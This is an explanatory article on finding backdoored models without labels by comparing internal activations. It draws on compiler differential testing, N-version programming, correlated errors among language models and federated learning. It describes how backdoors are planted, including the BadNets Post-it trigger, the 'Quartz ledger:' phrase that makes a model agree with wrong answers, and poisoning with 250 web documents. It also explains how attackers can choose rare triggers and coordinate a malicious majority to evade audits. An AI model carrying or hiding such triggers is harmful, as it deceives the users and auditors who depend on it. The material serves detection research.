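# Finding a backdoored model by comparing internal activations across many models without labels

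## Differential testing and the problem of hidden backdoors

Differential testing is a way to find faults in software without knowing the correct output. A tester gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike and treats disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong. Software engineers have long used it on compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, and researchers later applied it to neural networks. One use there is to search for backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. An auditor who suspects that one of a set of models has a backdoor feeds the same inputs to all of them, records the numbers each network computes internally, and looks for the model whose numbers stand out from the rest.

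The auditor can do this without labels, which are the correct answers for the inputs. This is the method's main appeal, because labels are often expensive and in some settings nobody will provide them.

### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it and then deciding whether the output is right. The second step is usually harder, and McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, called it the "ugliest problem in testing". An oracle is any source that gives the correct output for an input. Old tests can show that a result has changed, but this helps only if somebody established that the old result was correct. The outputs of randomly generated tests are even harder to check, because the tester would have to work through the computer's tedious steps by hand. A few failures, such as crashes, need no oracle because they are always wrong.

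Elaine Weyuker called programs "non-testable" when no oracle exists to check their output, or when finding the right answer is impractical. Many useful programs are non-testable, because people tend to write programs to get answers they do not already have. *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers by Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), found the problem especially bad for learned models. Nobody specifies what a network should do with every possible photograph. People can label photographs one at a time, but this is slow, and an image of random noise has no correct label.

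### McKeeman's method for C compilers

McKeeman's work on compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL led to a four-stage method that replaces the oracle with other compilers.

1. Generate test programs at random. Random characters are nearly useless, as they rarely get past the first stage of a compiler, which splits text into words and symbols. McKeeman's team therefore wrote out the grammar of C with a probability attached to each rule, and improved the generator through seven levels, from strings of characters up to programs that compile, run and print the values of their variables. Even the crude levels turned up bugs. One compiler crashed on the constant 1E1000.
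2. Run each program through several compilers and compare. If the compiler under test crashes or loops forever, or if the compiled programs print different results, the test is a candidate for exposing a bug. The system throws the other tests away.
3. Shrink the candidate. A script deletes a statement or replaces a constant with 1, then runs the test again. If the failure persists, the script keeps the shorter version; otherwise it undoes the change. McKeeman used 23 such transformations and often spent 10,000 or more compilations on one test, which typically cut a program of 500 to 600 lines to a few.
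4. Have a person look at what remains. Some candidates are duplicates and some are trivial. In others the compilers differ and both are right, because the C standard leaves certain choices open.

McKeeman describes differential testing as a way to use computer time to save human effort. The method exposed new bugs in C compilers every day that DIGITAL used it, most of them in the compilers used only for comparison. It was unpopular with the developers, who already had more bug reports than they could handle.

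### Csmith, and a vote among three compilers

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) gives better evidence of how many bugs differential testing can find. Over three years, the University of Utah team used Csmith, their generator of random C programs, to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs, which they reported to compiler developers. These included 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers classified 25 of the reported bugs as release-blocking.

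One of these bugs is small enough to follow by hand. The test function sets a signed one-byte variable x to 1 and an unsigned one-byte variable y to 255, and returns the result of the comparison x > y. C converts both values to ordinary integers before comparing them, and 1 does not exceed 255, so the function should return 0. Suppose a tester has three compilers, A, B and C, and the compiled programs return 0, 0 and 1. The tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the conversion rules, since correct compilers could not disagree here. With only A and C to hand, the tester would know that one of them was faulty and would not know which. B settles it, provisionally, against C. The real culprit was the heavily patched version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, which returned 1 at every optimisation level. (One way to arrive at 1 is to read the bits of 255 as a signed byte,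 which gives −1.)

A vote like this is informative only if the test program has a single correct meaning, and many C programs do not. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as following a null pointer or overflowing a signed integer, and places no limits on what a compiler does with a program that contains one. For another 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, the compiler may choose among several options. Yang and colleagues give the example of adding 1 to a signed integer x. Several compilers treated (x+1) > x as always true, yet also turned the largest integer plus one into the most negative integer. Both results are allowed because the overflow is undefined. A program that depends on such an overflow could therefore print different results under two correct compilers, and the tester would look for a bug that did not exist. Csmith avoids these programs by wrapping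 risky arithmetic in checks and by analysing its own code as it generates it. For a similar reason, its developers compared compilers only within groups that give integers the same width.

The vote also fails if the majority shares a mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suspected this was because most bugs are in code that works on a compiler's internal format, which differs a good deal between compilers. They conceded that an error common to all the compilers would go unnoticed.

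The approach still works on new software. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, tried it on a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude. In early tests, the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs. Regehr then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex repair 11 bugs using reduced test cases, and an overnight run of about 200,000 Csmith programs found no more bugs. Codex failed badly only once, on a test that contained undefined behaviour, so there was no bug to repair. Regehr did not take the clean overnight run as proof that the compiler was correct, and expected more bugs in parts of C that the generators do not cover.

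Engineers in industry often compare just two versions of a program, an old one that they trust and a new one that they do not. Gulzar, Zhu and Han, in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (2019), surveyed 117 engineers at Google, where hundreds of teams had adopted this form of the method. The engineers valued it because it needs no oracle, but they complained about noise, meaning differences in output that did not indicate a fault.

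### Models, activations and triggers

Testers had applied the same idea to the outputs of neural networks by 2017, when DeepXplore compared driving models. Comparing what happens inside the networks requires a little more vocabulary. A network processes an input in layers, and each layer consists of units. The number that a unit produces is its activation. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the activations of layer $i$ as a vector

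$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ holds the activations of the layer before, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and biases that training has fixed, and $\phi$ is a simple non-linear function applied to each entry. The first layer takes the input itself. The network's answer is a function of the last of these vectors, and ordinary testing looks at that answer alone.

Gu and colleagues also created the standard example of an image backdoor. They trained a network to find American street signs in photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Before training, they copied some of the pictures, pasted a trigger onto the signs (a yellow square the size of a Post-it note), and changed the label on the altered stop signs to "speed limit". The network was right on 89.3% of clean images, against 90.0% for one trained only on clean images, and it classified 90.3%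 of stop signs bearing the square as speed limits. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models (trained existing models a little further) to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" The questions often include a wrong guess from the user, such as Quito, and the model learns to answer Lima anyway. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the words "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and changed the target answer to agree with the user. The finished model still corrects the user's mistakes, but agrees that the capital is Quito when the question starts with those two words.

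Two figures describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs without the trigger. In Khilar's experiments, a working backdoor has an attack success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged at about 0.88. The attacker also needs clean accuracy to hold, because an owner would notice a drop.

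### Federated learning

A backdoored model can reach its victim in several ways. Gu and colleagues considered customers who pay an outside firm to train a network, and people who download a trained network and adapt it. Another way in is federated learning, in which many clients train copies of a shared model on private data and a server averages the results. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *FedDebug*, illustrate it with hospitals that want a joint model for diagnosing disease from chest X-rays and cannot share their patients' images. Training proceeds in rounds:

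- The server sends the current model to the hospitals.
- Each hospital trains its copy on its own X-rays, which its radiologists have labelled.
- Each hospital sends back the updated weights, and no images.
- The server combines the weights into a new shared model and starts the next round.

The usual way of combining them is a weighted average. If hospital $k$ returns weights $W_k$ after training on $n_k$ images, and the hospitals have $n$ images between them, the new model is

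$$W_{\text{new}} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} W_k$$

A single client can therefore push its changes into the model that everybody uses. The server would struggle to notice, because it holds every client's model but has no test images or labels to show which one performs worst. Asking the hospitals to test one another's models would require extra computation from them and might leak private data. This is the oracle problem again, but here it arises from privacy rules, so paying for labels would not solve it. Gulzar, who led the study at Google, also co-wrote *FedDebug*, which proposes comparing the clients' models with one another.

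### Why the outputs agree

Applying McKeeman's method directly, by giving every model the same ordinary inputs and comparing their answers, does not work against a competent attacker. The attacker has trained the backdoored model to answer ordinary inputs correctly, so on those inputs it agrees with the honest models about as often as they agree with each other. Gu and colleagues made the same point about testing with labels. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honest network, and in some cases slightly below it, so a buyer with a full set of correct labels would have accepted them.

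Later results are similar. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) compared pairs of face-recognition networks, which output a vector of numbers describing a face. On clean images, the similarity scores for a pair were virtually identical whether or not one of the networks had a backdoor. For language models, *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured attack success rates above 94% in every configuration, while scores on MT-Bench, a general test of conversational ability, fell by less than 1%.

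A tester is far less likely to hit a backdoor's trigger by luck than Csmith is to hit a compiler bug. Yang and colleagues could find bugs that showed up about once in a million programs, because running a million programs is feasible. Khilar's main model divides text into tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, and the trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long. Trying all of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token sequences would take some 185,000 years at a million prompts a second. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because close variants of a trigger may also set off the backdoor, and short triggers sometimes fire by accident. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, single-word triggers fired on about 1% of ordinary queries. With two or three words the rate fell to 0.3% or less, which is partly why the researchers settled on that length. An attacker can choose a trigger as rare as the attack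 allows. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) treats this rarity as part of what makes a backdoor useful, and assumes that an auditor's collection of ordinary prompts will contain almost none of the triggers.

Malicious compilers aside, the compiler bugs were accidents, and they occurred wherever someone had made a mistake. An attacker who plants a backdoor deliberately puts it where ordinary tests won't trigger it.

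### The case for looking inside

Two networks can give the same answer through different internal computations. Comparing activations could therefore reveal a backdoored network if planting the backdoor changes its computation even on inputs without the trigger, and changes it enough to distinguish the network from clean ones. This is plausible because the same weights process inputs with and without the trigger. Training a network to respond to a yellow square will probably also change how it processes a plain stop sign, even when its final answer stays the same.

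*FedDebug* states the general principle that "faulty executions are intrinsically different from correct ones", and predicts that the difference will appear in the internal values of a faulty client's model. However, the faults in its experiments were wrong labels, such as pictures of birds marked as cats. A client trained only on wrong labels performs badly on nearly every input, so it is much easier to detect than a model that behaves well until the input contains a trigger. Later that year, the same researchers applied the principle to backdoors in *FedDefender* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023), comparing clients' activations on synthetic inputs, with one malicious client in each round.

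Early evidence is mixed on whether the principle holds for backdoors. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking cakes. It subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first few tokens of random web text. The difference pointed to the subject of the training even though the text was unrelated to it. However, none of these models had a backdoor with a trigger, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. The method may therefore miss a backdoor planted by altering a fraction of an ordinary training set, because the rest of that set is ordinary text.

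In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues found groups of units in the last convolutional layer of the street-sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. The trigger did not affect the other units. If a backdoor is confined to units like these, an auditor who looks only at clean photographs may see little except some inactive units, which networks without backdoors also have. In the face-recognition result, the vectors that matched so well on clean images were the networks' final activations, so a comparison at that depth, at least, would not have exposed the backdoor. In March 2025, *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* still described it as unknown whether comparing internal representations could reveal poisoning.

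Even a clear difference in activations would not prove that a model has a backdoor. Correct compilers must print the same result for a Csmith program, so a single mismatch justifies a closer look. But activations will differ even between two clean networks if they were trained from different random starting points, on different data or with different settings. A compiler tester would face a similar problem if the test programs could contain undefined behaviour, since correct compilers could then print different results. An auditor has to distinguish the backdoor's effect from this ordinary variation, which is present on every input.

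## Choosing models that can check one another

Before recording any activations, the auditor must choose which models to compare. Compilers are a useful guide because they suit differential testing unusually well. Five conditions make a disagreement between compilers informative, but a set of neural networks meets them only partly.

| Condition | C compilers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| The versions share a specification | The C standard defines what a valid program does | The models share a task, but nobody has specified the right answer for every input |
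| Correct versions almost never disagree | Correct compilers give the same result on a Csmith program | Clean models' activations normally differ, by an amount that depends on their training |
| Test inputs can reach the faults | Random programs set off many bugs | Ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger |
| Different versions have different faults | Unrelated compilers seldom make the same mistake | Models with a common ancestor or common training data can have the same backdoor |
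| The faults do not hide | Bugs are accidents | An attacker can build a backdoor to pass the comparison |

When choosing models, it matters most that their faults differ. If every model in the set has the same backdoor, none of them stands out in the comparison. Most of the set also needs to be clean, because the auditor judges each model against the majority.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

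Engineers relied on independent faults long before anyone compared neural networks. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, all versions run on the same input, and the system uses the majority's output. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps. The case for this design assumes that the versions fail independently. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, two should then fail together on about one in a million. Some engineers argued that a second version would also make testing cheaper, since testers could treat matching outputs as correct.

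*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They accepted each program after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more. On each of these, they compared the program's 241 outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

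The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If failures were independent, the probability that more than one program fails on a given test would be

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1$$

where $P_0$ is the probability that none of them fails and $P_1$ the probability that exactly one does. The measured failure rates imply about 127 shared failures in a million tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. One pair shows how far this is from independence. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 tests and program 20, from California, failed 936, so chance alone would probably have produced no overlap at all. In fact, program 20 failed every one of the 323 tests that program 8 failed.

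The students had made the same mistakes separately. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. About half the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. They also suggested that testing might remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They had used a single, fairly small program and did not claim that the result would hold for others.

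Two programs that fail on the same input may still give different wrong outputs, and then a comparison catches both. Susan Brilliant and Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, looked at this more closely. Faults that behaved identically were very rare in the 27 programs. It was much more common for two faults to coincide on some inputs and to show up separately on others. For a given fault, they defined an overlap ratio $r$, the share of its failures on which all the other versions give the same wrong output. In the worst case, the expected number of tests needed to find the fault, relative to a tester who has an oracle, grows by a factor of

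$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

An overlap of 0.5 doubles the testing needed, and an overlap of 0.98 multiplies it by 50. A tester can often afford this because computer time is cheap. But at an overlap of 1, no amount of testing will find the fault.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Forty-eight programs, written in three programming languages by agents from several companies, passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Only 21 programs ever failed, and 121 of the 210 possible pairs among them failed on exactly the same tests. The most common mistake was to compute the circle through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle containing them. This mistake appeared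 in all three languages and in programs from different companies' agents.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one program that failed 10,469 tests, and in a group of three the other two could outvote it. No group of three failed more than 419 tests. Voting works well against one bad version, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters have made.

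### Shared errors among models

Language models have more in common than the students' programs did, because their developers train them on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random picking predicts, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. But agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture, so shared origins seem to be part of the explanation. It was also higher between more accurate models, even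 when they came from different companies.

In that study, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An auditor who picked these two as independent checks because they carried different company names might have been comparing two closely related models.

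Shared errors reduce the value of a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the correct answer 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option in 87% of cases and often outvoted the ones that were right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the loss as a number of independent votes. If $k$ models have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ between their errors, the effective number of votes is

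$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The nine models in that study had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would help little, because the total can never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Measuring models two at a time can also mislead about the whole set. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of all questions. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong together one time in eight. But if the third model is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together one time in four, even though the errors of any two are still independent. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and gives a real example. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while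 a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicts 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but that whole range is above the prediction.

These results are about answers. The insides of the networks could be more independent, since two models can reach the same answer by different routes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, checked this with 15 open models from five families. They gave the models true and false claims and trained a linear probe for each, which is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the claim is true. Suppose two probes wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The probability that both accept it is

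$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two probes had error rates of 10% and 5% on false claims, and their errors were independent, both would accept 0.5% of those claims. With a correlation of 0.28, the average for one type of probe, both would accept 2.3%, so comparing them would miss nearly half of the better probe's errors.

The models' own yes-or-no answers had a correlation of 0.25, so the probes' errors were no more independent than the errors in the answers. The probes shared fewer errors than the answers did (9.1% of false claims against 13.3%), but only because they were more accurate. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the rate of shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%. A probe reduces a vector of activations to one judgement about truth, so these figures do not show how a full comparison of activations would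 perform. They do suggest that examining activations does not make up for choosing models that are too similar.

Gorbett and colleagues also show why an auditor cannot calculate the errors two models share and subtract them. If both models accept a claim and its opposite, they must share an error, and the auditor can count such cases without labels. But if both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and reject the opposite claim, their wrong answers are consistent, so an auditor without labels cannot distinguish them from correct ones.

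All these errors are accidents, and an auditor looking for backdoors can tolerate many of them. If every model misreads the same blurred road sign, the auditor misses a mistake but not a backdoor. Tampering with a single model also doesn't make the others behave the same way, so a planted fault can be more independent than an accidental one. But sources of shared mistakes, such as common data or a common ancestor, can also give models the same backdoor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this argument about sets of models from different vendors. Vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes start from the same base model, so different vendor names are weak evidence of independence. The paper recommends measuring the correlation between models' errors and measuring it again whenever a model changes.

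### One backdoor in every participant

The simplest way for a set of models to share a backdoor is to inherit it from a common ancestor. Suppose ten companies download the same base model and fine-tune it for their own customers. If the base contains a backdoor that survives the fine-tuning, all ten products have it, and the overlap ratio is 1. An auditor who compares the ten will see the differences that fine-tuning made, but no model will stand out because of the backdoor. Even if the auditor happened to type the trigger, all ten would respond in much the same way.

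Public training data could have a similar effect on models that have no common ancestor, because developers collect much of their text from the web, where almost anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much text an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with an ordinary passage, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens, so that a model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

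One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. In these experiments, the percentage hardly mattered, and about the same number of documents worked even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

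This makes it harder to find a backdoor by comparing models. If an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, an amount that worked on one developer's model might be too diluted to work on another's. With a fixed number, the same 250 web pages could put the same backdoor into a small model and a large one, provided that both developers collected the pages and neither filtered them out. The two models could then respond to the trigger in the same way, even if they differed in size, architecture and owner.

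Nobody has yet shown this happening to finished products from several companies. Anthropic says the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. The study did not test whether a backdoor from early training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and previous research on this is inconclusive. In a related experiment, the researchers gave a model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. One company's later training might also remove a backdoor that another's leaves in place.

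Such variation would let the auditor see a difference, but the model that differs might not be the backdoored one. Suppose five developers collect the poisoned pages and one filters them out. The other four models have the backdoor, so the clean model stands out.

### Why most of the set has to be clean

Comparing two models, like comparing two compilers, doesn't show which one is at fault. If a unit has an activation of 0.2 in model A and 0.9 in model B on the same input, the gap is 0.7 whichever model the auditor starts from. Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, list this ambiguity among the main problems of differential testing for neural networks. A compiler tester can resolve a disagreement by reading the C standard, but no standard gives the correct value of an activation.

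A third model can break the tie. If model C has an activation of 0.3, then B looks like the odd one out. This reasoning assumes a clean majority, meaning that more than half of the compared models carry no backdoor. If one attacker supplied both A and C, the auditor could see the same three activations and flag B, the only clean model. Removing B would then leave only the attacker's models. Attackers who control a majority can therefore escape detection and also use the test to get clean models removed.

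The risk depends on whether the backdoors are coordinated, as well as on how many models have them. If six of ten models have backdoors from six unrelated attackers, they may differ from one another as much as from the clean models, and the four clean models could still form the largest group. But if one attacker controls all six, that attacker can make their activations look alike, and the auditor may mistake the six for the normal group.

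The auditor can avoid the need for a majority by comparing the suspect model with a reference model, which is assumed to be clean. Two models are then enough. The engineers at Google did something similar when they tested a new version of a program against a trusted old one. But the comparison can't establish that the reference is clean. If the reference has a backdoor too, the auditor is in the same position as the ten companies with one poisoned base.

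In federated learning, a server may have no reference model and little control over who takes part. It also usually draws only some of the clients for each round, so a clean majority in the whole population does not guarantee one in every draw. Suppose a share $p$ of a large population is malicious and the server draws ten clients at random. The probability that half or more of them are malicious is

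$$P(X \ge 5) = \sum_{x=5}^{10} \binom{10}{x} p^x (1-p)^{10-x}$$

If 20% of the population is malicious, the probability that exactly five of the ten clients drawn are malicious is 2.6%. The probability is 0.6% for six and about 0.1% for seven or more, which brings the total to 3.3%. If 30% of the population is malicious, the total is 15%. Most of these bad draws are ties of five against five. Malicious clients outnumber honest ones in 0.6% of rounds when 20% of the population is malicious, and in 4.7% when 30% is.

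Even a small chance of a bad draw in each round adds up over many rounds of training. With 20% malicious clients, the chance of at least one bad draw in 100 rounds is about 96%. Drawing more clients per round greatly reduces this chance, as the table shows.

| Clients drawn | Half or more malicious, if 20% of the population is | Half or more malicious, if 30% of the population is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 21.6% |
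| 10 | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| 50 | under 0.001% | 0.2% |

These calculations assume that the server selects clients fairly and that the attacker cannot increase the malicious share. An attacker who can register hundreds of fake clients violates the second assumption, and once the malicious share passes one half, selecting more clients makes a malicious majority more likely. The experiments in *FedDefender* had one malicious client per round, which is well within the safe range.

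A single bad round can also have lasting effects. If the server accepts backdoored updates, every client it selects next, honest or not, starts from a model that may contain the backdoor. Honest training might gradually remove it, but until then, comparing the clients' models with one another will not reveal the backdoor because they all inherited it.

### Three kinds of set

A single backdoored model is easier to detect among similar models, because the clean ones differ little from one another. But models that have more in common also have more ways of acquiring the same backdoor. The sets of models that auditors can realistically assemble differ in how they trade off sensitivity against the risk of a shared backdoor.

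Models from federated clients are the most alike. In each round, they start from the same weights and train for a short time, so the honest copies should remain fairly close. Comparing them therefore has a good chance of exposing a backdoor that one client adds in that round, but not one that was already in the starting model. Honest copies still differ because clients train on different data, so a model from a hospital with unusual patients could look suspicious even if it has no backdoor. The server can draw on many clients, which makes a clean majority more likely, but it may have very little information about who they are.

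Clean fine-tunes of one base model usually differ more from one another, and less predictably, because their owners choose different data, settings and amounts of training. However, the auditor often has the base model and can use it as a reference. Comparing each fine-tune with the base shows what its owner added, including any backdoor planted during fine-tuning, but misses a backdoor already in the base because it cancels out. Whether most of the fine-tunes are clean depends on who made them, and an attacker could publish several under different names.

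Separately trained models offer the best chance that a backdoor is in only one of them, but they are also the hardest to compare, because clean models vary most when trained separately. The set is also likely to be small. Sekhon and Fleming (2019) point out in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* that using several networks as an oracle works only where several accurate ones exist. Many tasks have few, and the same experts may have built them with the same methods and the same errors. In a set of three, a majority is clean only if at most one model is backdoored. Separately trained models also still overlap in their public training data.

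An auditor can compare the fine-tunes of a base model to look for a single dishonest fine-tuner, and compare the base with a model that another developer trained from scratch to look for a backdoor in the base. Neither comparison is likely to reveal a backdoor that entered both developers' models through the same web pages.

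## Making activations comparable between models

After choosing a set of models, the auditor must decide which activations to compare. The outputs of two compilers can be compared line by line, but unit 17 of one neural network need not correspond to unit 17 of another. Training starts from random weights, so a unit that responds to red octagons may end up in position 17 in one network and position 204 in another.

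The numbering of hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose two units with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ feed an output of $3a_1 + 5a_2$. If we swap the units, along with their incoming weights, and change the output to $5a_1 + 3a_2$, the network's output stays the same for every input, but an input that used to produce the activations (1, 0) now produces (0, 1). Units in any hidden layer can be swapped this way, and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) accordingly describes the hidden units of different networks as having "no natural correspondence".

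Networks can also differ by more than swaps. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations $X$ by weights $W$. As Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, point out, any invertible matrix $A$ can then change the activations without changing the result, provided that the weights change to match:

$$(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$$

The matrix might swap units, stretch the activations, or rotate them so that each new unit mixes old ones. So two networks could do the same computation in different coordinates, and a unit-by-unit comparison would show a large difference between them.

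Parra (2026) ran into this problem when copying parts of one model into another in *Language, Not Code Abstraction*. Parra trained 25 small language models on five kinds of text (English stories, Python, C, assembly and machine code) and measured how well their activations predicted brain scans of people reading. The English models predicted the scans best. Copying all twelve blocks of layers from an English model into a code model did not transfer this advantage. When Parra also copied the embeddings, which turn each token into a vector for the first block, copying four blocks was enough. The blocks apparently needed input in the coordinates they were trained with, although Parra notes that the code models' embeddings might simply have lacked the necessary information.

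### Models with a common starting point

Federated clients and fine-tunes of one base model largely avoid this problem because each unit starts out the same in every copy. Training changes the weights in small steps and has no mechanism for swapping two units, so after a short run, unit 17, for example, should still respond to much the same inputs in every copy.

The match will probably weaken with longer training, larger steps and more varied data. An auditor can check it on two clean copies by correlating each unit in one with every unit in the other over a few thousand inputs. If the match holds, each unit in one copy will usually correlate most strongly with the same-numbered unit in the other.

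When the units match, simple comparisons work. The auditor can call a unit "on" if its activation exceeds a threshold, often zero, and count the units that are on in one model and off in the other. To take the size of the activations into account, the auditor can use cosine distance or Euclidean distance:

$$d_{\cos}(a,b) = 1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} \qquad\qquad d_{\text{Euc}}(a,b) = \|a-b\|$$

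These can disagree about which model is the odd one out. Suppose model A produces the activations (2, 0, 1, 0) on some input, and the auditor compares three other models with it.

| Model | Activations | Units that switch on or off | Cosine distance from A | Euclidean distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, 0, 2, 0) | 0 of 4 | 0 | 2.24 |
| C | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 2 of 4 | 0.2 | 1.41 |
| D | (2, 0.1, 1, 0) | 1 of 4 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

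Every activation in model B is twice as large as in A, and only Euclidean distance makes B look unusual. Model D responds weakly in a unit that is inactive in A. This changes the on/off pattern as much as a strong response would, but barely changes the cosine distance. However, a harmless activation of 0.001 in that unit would also change the pattern. Raising the threshold for counting a unit as on removes such noise, but it also removes any part of a backdoor that is equally weak.

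### Comparing models up to a rotation

An auditor could try to match individual units between separately trained models. Kornblith and colleagues describe how Li and colleagues paired units by correlation in 2015, and how Wang and colleagues looked in 2018 for groups of units in one network that could reproduce a group in another. The matching groups in intermediate layers were very small. Most later methods therefore ignore individual units and compare how two models arrange the same inputs.

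The most widely used of these is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as a way to compare networks. The auditor runs $n$ inputs through both models and records one layer of each. The matrix $X$ holds the first model's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and $Y$ holds the second model's. The layers need not have the same number of units. After subtracting each column's mean, the auditor calculates linear CKA as

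$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There is an equivalent calculation that is easier to picture. For each model, make an $n \times n$ table of the dot products between the activation vectors of every two inputs. The table records which inputs the model represents as alike. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves the dot products unchanged, so it leaves CKA unchanged too.

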